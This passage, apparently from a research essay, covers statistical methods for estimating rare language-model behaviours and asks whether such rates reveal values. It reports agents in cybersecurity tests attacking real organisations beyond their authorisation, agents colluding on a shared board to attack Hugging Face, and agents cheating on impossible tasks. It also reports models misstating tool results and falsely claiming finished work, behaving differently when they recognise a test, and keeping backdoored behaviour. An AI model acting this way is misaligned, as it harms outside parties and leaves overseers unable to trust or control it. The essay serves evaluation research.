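Grouping replies badly makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The ideal grouping would use r(t), the rate given the text so far, but nobody knows that rate in advance. Liu and colleagues instead use the model's internal activity as a signal of where a reply is heading. The same replies can be reused if the definition of the behavior changes, which is useful for value attributions. Researchers who disagree about whether an omission counts as dishonest could score the same replies and each get an unbiased estimate.

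### Forecasting from a small test

All of these methods estimate the rate for one prompt at a time. A company also needs to know the rates for prompts it has not tested, including the worst of the millions that users will send. Jones and colleagues forecast these rates with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

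Let Q(n) be the behavior rate that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score,

ψ(n) = −log(−log Q(n))

and assume that, for the highest rates, the score follows a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line, because the largest values drawn from a wide range of distributions follow one of three patterns, and one of those patterns produces such a line. The researchers estimate the line's parameters, a and b, from the ten highest-scoring prompts in a small test, then extend the line to larger values of n.

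The line implies that the exponent of the rate shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. If one test prompt in 100 has a rate above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a rate above 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It should next shrink to 2.67 and then to 1.78. The forecast rate is therefore about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000, although no prompt in the test came close to either rate.

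Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true rate 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest rate among 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

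But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Because the line is fitted to only ten prompts, the forecast depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the test.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each prompt and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts of the highest rate were much more accurate in this experiment, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

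Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions, which are more relevant to values. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about whether to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant. When no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%, the forecast of the highest probability was wrong by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues note that a multiple-choice answer may not match what a model does in an open-ended task.

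They also found that the chance of at least one harmful reply across many prompts could be high even when no single prompt had a high rate of harmful replies. Removing the worst prompts would do little to reduce this risk.

### Rarity over prompts alone

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present RareTrap, a method that considers only variation across prompts. They used greedy decoding for ten open models, so each prompt has in principle a single reply, and a probability of 1% means that 1% of prompts bring out the behavior. They tested for replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that repeat themselves almost endlessly. Neither behavior has much to do with values, but the method needs only the prompts and replies.

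RareTrap approaches a rare event in stages. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which the researchers set a lower limit of 6,000 tokens, the longest tenth of the replies to 1,000 random prompts exceeded 492 tokens. The software then searched for new prompts among those that pass 492 tokens, and a tenth of those replies exceeded 1,022. A tenth of the next batch exceeded 2,243, and about 23% of the last batch reached 6,000. The probability for a random prompt is the product:

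0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 ≈ 0.00023

That is about one prompt in 4,300, from 3,700 requests. The same number of random prompts would on average have produced less than one such reply. (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ran with their providers' default sampling, so their figures mix rarity over prompts with rarity over samples.)

Working in stages requires a behavior that comes in degrees, because the software must rank harmless replies by how close they are to the target. This is possible for length but not for a flat lie in answer to a yes-or-no question, since an honest "no" doesn't show how close the model came to saying "yes". Someone with access to the next-token distribution could see this.

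### What outsiders cannot measure

The more efficient methods for a single prompt need more than the model's replies. Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, and Liu and colleagues' method needs its internal activity. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, could read the probabilities that Claude assigned to its tokens. An outside tester who wants to estimate how often a closed model shows a behavior in one context usually has to count replies. If the behavior never occurs in 3,000 replies, the 3/n rule lets the tester conclude little more than that its rate is probably below one in 1,000.

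### The choice of prompts

Even with access, researchers would still have to choose which prompts to test. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. Rewording changed the estimated rates by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated rate rose from about one in a million to 19%.

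Part of such a jump could come from under-coverage in the lower estimate, so the researchers checked by sampling directly. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 replies to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimated rate. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% with the original to 61% with the rewording for Llama 3.1 8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. The rewordings mostly kept the meaning, though some dropped details that may have made a request sound worse.

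As with the moral dilemmas, a very low rate for one wording is weak evidence that a model reliably refuses that kind of request. A low rate across many rewordings would be much better evidence.

Averages over prompts have the opposite weakness, because they depend on the mix of prompts. If every prompt fails 1% of the time, the average is 1% for any mix. But if 1% of prompts always fail, a test set with twice that share of them gives an average of 2% for the same model. Eshra and colleagues saw larger effects. They built each prompt from 40 tokens chosen at random with the help of a smaller model, and changing that smaller model shifted some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B gave an overlong reply 55% of the time with one set of prompts and 0.9% with another. The researchers describe their figures as reference measures for comparing models, "not as estimates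 of deployment prevalence".

Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source, and suggest that developers could draw test prompts from past usage. They did not study what happens when the source changes. People who want a chatbot to misbehave will change their prompts after each refusal, and users with new purposes will send prompts that earlier logs don't contain. A forecast fitted to last month's conversations could be accurate for similar conversations and still miss a behavior that appears only when the chatbot gets a new tool or a new kind of customer.

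## Behavior rates in agent tests and real use

Researchers can take contexts from real use, in the proportions in which they occur, instead of inventing test prompts. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) identified the values that appear in real conversations with a language model and arranged them in a hierarchy.

Counts of this kind pool many contexts. If conversations of type x make up a share w(x) of the total, then

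pooled rate = Σ w(x) × P(behavior | x)

How often a chatbot shows a behavior in real use depends on its probability of that behavior in each kind of conversation and on how often its users start each kind. In an invented example, chatbot A makes false claims in 1% of its coding conversations and 10% of its medical ones, while chatbot B does so in 2% and 12%. A is more truthful in both kinds of conversation. But if 80% of A's conversations are medical and 80% of B's are about coding, the pooled rates are 8.2% for A and 4% for B, so A looks about twice as dishonest. Conversations also reveal a value only when they call for it, so a chatbot used mostly to fix spreadsheets gives little sign of how it ranks honesty against loyalty.

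### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Giving two models the same conversations is one way to separate differences between the models from differences between their users. OpenAI does this to forecast how a new model will behave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, chose messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept the text up to that point, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model judged whether the reply showed any of 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the researchers applied the same judge to the new model's real conversations.

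The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, leaving out business customers and conversations with attached files. The table shows their results for six behaviors related to honesty, as rates per 100,000 replies. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real outcomes, but after GPT-5.4 had been released.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
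|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished a task it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Claiming first-hand experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

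The researchers collected about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4. If its real rates come from that many replies, the 95% interval for the first row is about 196 to 217, which includes the forecast. For the last row, the interval is about 31 to 40. The forecast there was about 20 times too low, a difference too large to be due to chance in the real sample.

Overall, the forecasts did better at predicting large changes than small ones. When the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, was correct in 7. The 95% intervals are wide, at 64% to 99.8% and 25% to 81% respectively. The simulation was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2, and a statistical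 test that the researchers had specified in advance found no overall advantage.

The largest errors came from the test set-up. When the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations, the weights and the text were the same as in real use, but some behavior rates were very different. They suspect that most of the mismatch arose because their sampling software differed from ChatGPT's. Without this problem, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A behavior's rate therefore depends on the whole set-up, not just the weights and the text.

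Rates also varied while the model stayed the same, and for the typical category this week-to-week variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of it. A difference between two models' pooled rates therefore does not necessarily mean that their values differ.

The rate of 207 in 100,000 for misstated tool results is a share of all replies, including those in which the model used no tools. If the model used a tool in one reply out of ten, the rate among those replies would be about 2%. Because the researchers sampled only one reply per conversation, the figures don't show whether the risk is similar across conversations or concentrated in a few.

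Outsiders can run a weaker version of the test with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the method picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time.

Eshra and colleagues point out that the simulation becomes less precise as behaviors become rarer. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search for new kinds of misbehavior would find any that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. A behavior needs a rate of about one in 35,000 to be almost certain of appearing that often. ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behavior just below that rate could occur about 70,000 times a day without the search finding it.

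### When a model can recognize a test

Another advantage of real conversations over written tests is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a finished transcript came from a test. They also checked whether the model had written in its hidden reasoning that it was taking a test, and looked for reasoning about how someone would check or score its work.

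| Measure | Written tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy labels the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning states that this is a test (alignment tests only) | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| The reasoning considers how someone will check the work (alignment tests only) | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

In the simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

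If a value is a propensity, signs of a test are part of the context, like the signs of oversight that Voudouris and colleagues would include in a response curve. A test that the model recognizes still measures a real behavior rate, but only for contexts that contain those signs. Suppose a chatbot hides its mistakes in 1% of replies when nothing suggests a test and in 0.1% when something does. Written tests that it recognizes would give a rate of 0.1%. Real use, where about 5% of conversations look like tests, would give 0.96%. Neither figure is the chatbot's true level of honesty, but the tenfold gap between the two contexts is evidence about its values, because it shows that part of its honesty depends on whether it seems to be observed.

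Recognition can also vary between samples. Given the same context, a model's reasoning may include a remark that the situation looks like a test in some samples but not others, and that remark then affects the rest of the reply.

Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, which are models that act over many steps by running programs and using websites. An agent's behavior depends on files and services that change, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They then showed a judge a real and a simulated transcript and asked which was real. When the imitator had aids such as the original conversation, a copy of the code and examples of past responses, the judge chose the simulated transcript 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from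 guessing. Without these aids, the judge chose it only 11.6% of the time.

### When the simulation is real

In some recent tests, agents made the opposite error and treated the real world as a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. The models' task was to break into a simulated target. In six runs, a model gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

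Six in 141,006 runs is about 4.3 per 100,000. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000. But four of the six were runs of the same test and attacked the same organization, so the true uncertainty is larger.

In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs, and found no others of similar severity in a search of about 481 million transcripts. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Anthropic also simulated the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked outside systems. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of the simulations, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

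The rates of one in 69 million, four in 100,000 and 80% are compatible because they have different denominators. The first is low mainly because few transcripts involved a cyberattack exercise with an accidental internet connection. The 80% rate was measured in a context very close to the original incident, so it shows what the model tends to do under those conditions. Estimating how often the public will encounter the behavior requires a rate over ordinary use. The replication that produced the 80% was a simulation, and the newer models took harmful action only after stating that it was one, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

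Anthropic also resampled the original runs from points partway through. An internal research model had originally stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real, but it continued in most of the resampled runs, so its apparent restraint may have been due to chance.

Anthropic edited the evidence in the transcripts, which changed the models' behavior to different degrees. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was allowed. It proceeded significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, but clearer signs that the environment was real hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its statements were therefore a poor guide to what its behavior depended on, and Anthropic withdrew its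 earlier claim that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. AISI attributes two of the 19 actions, both in one run, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine runs.

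| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | below 7% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same rate and all the runs were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The intervals in the table are therefore too narrow, and the evidence for a difference between the models is weaker than the 2% figure implies.

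The 122 runs also mix several contexts. AISI was comparing two simulated networks, and in some runs an error in the prompt made the challenge falsely appear unsolvable by permitted means. An agent that breaks the rules only when there seems to be no other way to finish its task has a different tendency from one that breaks them regardless. AISI found unsanctioned actions even in some runs where the agent had everything it needed, but separate rates for the two conditions would be more useful than the pooled 8%.

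AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, so the rates do not apply to the products the public uses. Anthropic reports that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents in its own tests. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is in other contexts.

### Agents that read each other's messages

The largest incident involved OpenAI's agents in July 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test, and they were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR estimates that a research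 model not intended for release ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

Seven hundred out of 1,200 is 58%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 61% by the usual formula. But the rate depends heavily on which agents are counted. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. Of all the agents that OpenAI launched, at most 3.5% joined, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. The agents on the board were not a random sample, since many had gone looking for ways to cheat after mistakenly being given an impossible task.

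A more basic problem with the interval is that its formula assumes each agent's choice is independent of the others'. On the board, participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported an early success. Each agent's context included what other agents had written, so one early random draw could change the probabilities for hundreds of agents.

In an invented version, an early success happens in 30% of incidents. If it happens, 90% of the agents join the attack, and if it does not, 5% join. Averaged over many incidents, an agent joins 30.5% of the time, but an observer of any one incident would see a rate of about 90% or about 5%. Statisticians describe this loss of information with an effective sample size,

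n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between the choices of two agents in the same incident. The correlation is 0 if they choose independently and 1 if they always choose alike. In this example ρ is about 0.72, so 1,200 agents provide as much information about the average as 1.4 independent agents would.

The 58% is therefore the outcome of a single trial of a set-up that included all the agents, their tasks and the board. To measure that set-up's propensity to produce an attack, OpenAI would have to rerun the whole test many times. One agent's propensity is easier to define. A researcher could give an isolated agent a fixed copy of the board, sample its next action many times, and repeat this with copies from earlier and later in the incident. The resulting response curve would show how strongly the agent's choice depends on what its peers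 are doing.

Such a curve would be evidence about the agents' values. According to METR, the agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined because they thought it would help the group and because they tended to help their peers. An agent that joins 90% of the time on a busy board and almost never on an empty one differs from an agent that joins half the time on both, even if their average rates are the same. METR could not measure this curve for the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

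## What a rare act says about a model's values

A user tells a chatbot in confidence that she is looking for another job. She then asks it to write an email to her manager about next week's meetings and to leave out the job search. A tester samples the email 10,000 times with identical settings, and only one sample mentions the job search.

If a chatbot leaks something a user told it in confidence once in 10,000 samples, the 95% confidence interval for its leak rate runs from about one in 400,000 to about one in 1,800. But even an exact rate would not settle whether the chatbot values the user's confidentiality.

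### The support problem

The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so under plain sampling every possible email has some chance of appearing, including those that betray the user. The support of a language model's distribution, meaning the set of outputs with non-zero probability, contains nearly everything that its vocabulary can spell.

The mere possibility that a model will act a certain way does not show that it values acting that way. If it did, every model, even an untrained network with random weights, would value both loyalty and betrayal, because sampling could produce either. Top-p sampling removes some outcomes, but without regard to their meaning.

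The size of the rate does carry information. If a program picked 60 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 199,997, the chance of any particular 60-token email would be about one in 10³¹⁸. Even if a vast number of wordings gave the secret away, such a program would in practice never write one. A leak once in 10,000 samples is enormously more common than chance would make it, so it comes from something the model learned, though that may be only a habit of mentioning whatever is in the context. Ward and colleagues similarly would not credit a program that replies at random with a good trait just because its replies happened to fit it.

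### Thresholds, baselines and severity

The simplest solution is to set a fixed threshold that a propensity must meet to count as a value. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (2024) points out that dispositions come in degrees. For example, a thin glass is more fragile than a sturdy vase. The vase would also break if thrown hard enough, but we reserve "fragile" for things that break easily. Miller (2015) treats virtues the same way in *Aristotle, Contemporary Psychology, and the Space between Virtue and Vice*, an unpublished conference paper. A trait must meet certain criteria to count as honesty, but people whose traits meet them can still be weakly or deeply honest.

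A tester could decide in advance that a chatbot counts as keeping confidences if it leaks fewer than one in 5,000. This rule is easy to check, but the threshold is arbitrary, and almost any chatbot will pass if the test contains only easy cases.

Comparing against a baseline accounts for easy cases, because the baseline does well on them too. In *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics*, Alfano (2013) considers how much a virtue should help us predict behavior, and asks that people with the virtue act on it at a rate significantly better than one would expect without it. If a randomly chosen person would refrain from lying in some situation with a probability of 0.7, Alfano finds it disappointingly weak to require only a probability of at least 0.7 from an honest person.

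The baseline for a chatbot could be a rival, an earlier version or a human assistant, and whether its leak rate looks good depends on which is used. A leak rate of one in 10,000 is 300 times lower than a baseline of 3% and 100 times higher than a baseline of one in a million. The sample must also be large enough to show the difference. A baseline that leaks once in 5,000 samples on average would still produce one leak or none in 10,000 samples about 41% of the time.

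Severity weighting multiplies the rate of each behavior by the harm it does. Suppose a rude reply does one unit of harm and occurs 1% of the time, while a leaked secret does 1,000 units and occurs once in 10,000 replies. The expected harm per reply is 0.01 from rudeness and 0.1 from leaks, so leaks are the greater concern. But the weights measure consequences, which can vary while the model stays the same. For example, a leak would do no harm if the recipient already knew the secret.

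Severity is more useful as something a tester can vary. Suppose chatbot A leaks lunch plans once in 1,000 times and job searches once in 100,000, while chatbot B leaks both once in 10,000. B passes the threshold of one in 5,000 for both kinds of secret, and A fails it for lunch plans. But A leaks less often when the stakes are higher, as we should expect from a system that gives weight to the user's interests.

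We therefore think a response curve over severity, compared with the same curve for a baseline, is the best evidence of the three. A threshold is still necessary to decide whether to use the chatbot.

### Being kind and never betraying

Some values are graded priorities. A kind person is occasionally short with people, and one sharp reply in 10,000 is no reason to stop calling them kind. Alfano discusses the philosopher Robert Adams's distinction between virtues tied to imperfect duties, such as generosity, and virtues tied to perfect duties, such as chastity. Someone can be generous while giving only occasionally, but someone who keeps their wedding vows only sometimes is not chaste.

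Alfano distinguishes low-fidelity virtues from high-fidelity ones, and counts honesty and trustworthiness as high-fidelity. A high-fidelity virtue requires near-perfect consistency, so someone who passes up only 80% of their chances to cheat on a spouse is not chaste. But it doesn't require perfection, and keeping 9,999 secrets out of 10,000 could meet the standard.

A commitment to never betray a user allows no exceptions. After one betrayal, it is false that the chatbot never betrays a user. With plain sampling, its probability of doing so was above zero even before anyone tested it. A defender can still say that the chatbot is sincerely committed to never betraying a user but carries out that commitment imperfectly.

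People can hold a commitment and still sometimes fail to act on it. A doctor who vows to protect her patients' secrets but once leaves a file on a train has broken her vow without giving it up. Alfano similarly allows that a temperate person may occasionally fail to treat moderation as a reason, and cites Aristotle's remark that a virtuous person is still virtuous when asleep.

The defense that a leak was a lapse from a real commitment to privacy would also fit a chatbot that leaked half of its users' secrets, so it needs evidence besides the leak rate. A doctor who left a patient's file on a train could show such a commitment by trying to get the file back, telling the patient and no longer reading files on trains. A tester can look for similar behavior by putting the leaking email into the conversation as the chatbot's own earlier reply and sampling what it writes next. The defense gains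 support if the chatbot warns the user in 95 of 100 continuations, and fails if it hides the leak in 95.

A weakness of this test is that training may have taught the chatbot to apologize for anything. Its apologies would be more convincing if it also leaked no more often when somebody gained from the leak. A chatbot without memory between conversations cannot change its habits afterwards, as the doctor does.

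Even a sincere commitment from the model would not give the user a guarantee. If she needs one, it has to come from the rest of the product, such as software that shows her every email before sending it, rather than from the model's weights.

### Slips, weak wills and mixed characters

Philosophers have long distinguished the ways people fall short of their values. In the traditional scheme that Miller takes from Aristotle, virtuous people have no desire to do wrong, continent people have such desires but overrule them, and incontinent (weak-willed) people know what is right but regularly give in. The doctor who lost the file had no wish to reveal anything, so her lapse was a slip, which fits none of these categories.

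A sampled reply can look like a slip, as when an odd token early in the email leads into a sentence about the job search. It can look more like weakness of will when the reasoning concludes that the secret must stay out of the email and the email then reveals it. This second resemblance is superficial, though, because nothing in the text shows a desire that overpowered the conclusion.

The philosophers John Doris and Gilbert Harman doubted that this vocabulary describes people well. Alfano reports that they argued situations influence behavior far more than character does. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* summarizes their conclusion as the claim that most people have no stable traits that hold across situations, and notes that it drew many replies. Miller takes a middle position. He writes that over a month or a year, many of us treat people in need virtuously, continently,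 incontinently and viciously at different times. He therefore adds a category of mixed traits, which are neither virtues nor vices.

Which of these views fits the chatbot better depends on when it leaks as well as how often. If it leaks once in 10,000 times whatever the situation, it is far more consistent than the people Doris had in mind. If it leaks every time the manager's message sounds urgent, and one message in 10,000 does, its overall rate is the same, but a mixed trait describes it better.

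In the psychologist William Fleeson's whole trait theory, as *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* explains it, a trait is a distribution of momentary states, with both an average and a spread, so variation is part of the trait itself. A talkative person has many talkative moments and some silent ones. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites figures showing that differences between people account for only 18% to 33% of the variance in states for the five broad traits psychologists use most. The rest is variation within the same person over time.

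According to *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?*, research by Fleeson and colleagues suggests that people, too, will all eventually express the whole range of possible personality states. One quiet evening therefore doesn't make someone an introvert, but people still differ in how often they express each state. *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model* reports Fleeson's finding that both the average and the spread of these states are stable characteristics of a person.

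The spread matters most in the tail. Suppose two people both average 6 on a seven-point scale of discretion, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. If their states followed bell curves, the first would fall below 3 about once in a billion moments and the second about once in 740. A test that reported only the average would give them the same score.

### One person and a million copies

Suppose a person is told 20 secrets a year for 50 years and has a one in 10,000 chance of betraying each. About 90.5% of such people would never betray one. A chatbot that betrays secrets at the same rate and is told a million of them would betray about 100.

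Scale does not by itself change what the chatbot values, because its probability of acting this way on each occasion is the same as hers. It does increase the harm the tendency does, and it reveals rare behavior that nobody would ever observe in one person.

Unlike people, copies of a model also share their failures, so a wording that always produces a leak in one copy does so in every copy. A person's lapse usually has a history, such as exhaustion or a quarrel, and then becomes part of that history. The tester's 10,000 samples all start from the same text, so they have no separate histories, and a leak in one doesn't affect the others.

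The comparison with Fleeson's distributions is limited because they combine many situations from one person's life. They correspond more closely to a model's rate pooled over many contexts than to its rate for a single prompt.

### Scattered errors and coherent aims

Suppose the tester continues to a million samples and finds 100 leaks, a rate of one in 10,000. Most of the leaked emails might mention the job search in a stray clause, while the others contain unrelated mistakes about dates and names. Or, at the same rate, the model might disclose the job search deliberately in 95 of the 100, with hidden reasoning about winning the manager's trust and a note telling the user that her secret is safe.

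Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to measure how consistent a model's failures are. They split its error on a task into two parts,

error = bias² + variance

where bias is the error of the model's average answer and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. They call variance divided by total error the error-incoherence. A value of 0 means that the model always fails in the same way, and a value of 1 means that all its errors are inconsistent.

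Hägele and colleagues sampled models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually at least 30 times per question, on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the, second trend was less clear. Averaging several answers reduced the variance. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced systems on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

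This supports the view that many failures are scattered, but it cannot settle the question about rare acts. With 30 samples per question, a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 times has only a 0.3% chance of appearing. The measure also cannot separate the two kinds of leak. If the correct outcome is 0 (no leak) and a leak is 1, then for a leak rate of p

error = p, bias² = p², variance = p(1 − p)

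and the error-incoherence is 1 − p, or 99.99% for our chatbot. Every rare act counts as incoherent on this calculation, even an elaborate plan, because the measure compares samples with each other and ignores how the steps within one sample fit together. Hägele and colleagues note that their tasks all needed a well-defined target, and that finding hidden goals in open-ended behavior remains important.

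It probably matters whether the steps of a rare act are independent. Suppose a leak takes an agent ten steps, from finding the manager's private address to deleting the sent copy. If each step were an independent slip with a probability of 1%, all ten would occur once in 10²⁰ runs. Seeing the sequence once in 10,000 runs would show that the later steps are likely once the first has happened. The model can pursue the aim competently but rarely starts. A context that made the first step more likely could therefore sharply raise the rate of leaks.

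However, a blunder harms the user whose secret got out just as much as a deliberate leak would. Language models can easily produce coherent text, since a single odd word can lead to a page of consistent plotting. Macar and colleagues' blackmail experiment also suggests that reasoning that mentions an aim may not be what produced the act.

We think these objections rule out drawing conclusions from a single coherent reply, but not from 95 independent replies that favor the same party. A tester can go further with a definition of intention that Ward and colleagues use, under which a system intends an outcome if it changes its reply when the context guarantees that outcome anyway. For example, a chatbot that tells a user having a heart attack to call an ambulance might advise aspirin instead if the ambulance is already coming. Our tester could add to the prompt that the manager already knows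 about the job search. The leaks should then become rarer if they were meant to inform the manager, but not if they were stray clauses. Because the model's replies vary anyway, the tester has to compare leak rates, and at one leak in 10,000 replies this would take tens of thousands of samples of each version.

Rare leaks would be evidence of a competing priority if they were coherent and became more frequent as the reward for leaking grew. The mixture reading would describe that priority as a rarely selected character. Scattered leaks whose frequency doesn't depend on the reward are evidence of unreliability, and little evidence of what the chatbot values.

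### The Aristotelian argument

There is a more general objection to inferring values from samples. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, starts from Aristotle's view that virtue lies in a settled disposition, or *hexis*, and not in acts alone. A virtuous person and a merely continent one may do the same thing, but only the continent one has to overcome a contrary inclination. Zare argues that, similarly, a language model's outputs sampled under given conditions do not uniquely identify the dispositions behind them. The 9,999 discreet emails could come from a stable grasp of why secrets matter, a reaction to signs of a test, or a strategy of hiding a different aim.

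If a sincere system and a strategic one would both keep the secret 99.99% of the time in some context, sampling from that context won't distinguish them, whether we take 100 samples or ten million. Zare cites experiments in which models trained with hidden triggers kept the triggered behavior through later safety training, and in which a model complied selectively when it inferred that it was being observed.

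Zare adds that two systems may act the same way in a situation but differ in how accurately they read it. The model might have written our one leaking email because it misread the situation, for example by treating the request as part of a story. So the rare act doesn't show that the model has a vice, for the same reason that its ordinary acts don't show that it has a virtue.

Zare proposes separating the possibilities by disturbing the model's internal activity for a while, then stopping and measuring whether its behavior recovers in contexts that don't repeat the original instructions. The test needs a second system that behaves identically beforehand but acquired that behavior differently, such as through a prompt instead of training. If both recover equally well, the test doesn't distinguish them. Recovery alone doesn't show that a model's values are good, since a stable vice would recover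 too.

A propensity theorist can accept much of this. Sampling in more contexts, including ones without signs of a test, rules out many rival explanations, and Zare's test itself measures behavior rates under unusual conditions. The remaining disagreement is about two systems that would behave alike in every context and under every disturbance. A propensity theorist would say they have the same values, while a follower of Aristotle would say one may still act for better reasons. Zare also holds that literal character requires a system to have its own stakes, a continuous history and an integrated model of itself, which current language models lack. On that view, no set of rates could show that today's chatbots are virtuous, but rates could still show how dependable they are.

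### A form for value claims

A value claim that others can check should define the behavior and name the system, the decoding rule, the range of contexts, the rate and the uncertainty. For honesty, *Position* (2026) proposes that a system should not produce outputs that its own probability distributions indicate are false or misleading, leave things out strategically, or distort its confidence to win approval. Testers can then compare a statement with the system's token probabilities, but these partly reflect how often people write something, and outsiders often cannot see them. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) divides a machine's honesty into facets that include openness about its intentions, transparency about data and manipulativeness. A low rate of false statements does not show how a system does on any of these facets.

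The table applies the form to "this model is honest", with invented figures and a narrow definition of dishonesty.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Version 2 of the chatbot, with its public system prompt and no tools |
| Decoding rule | Temperature 1, top-p 0.99 |
| Range of contexts | 100,000 conversations drawn at random from last month's use, with one reply to each |
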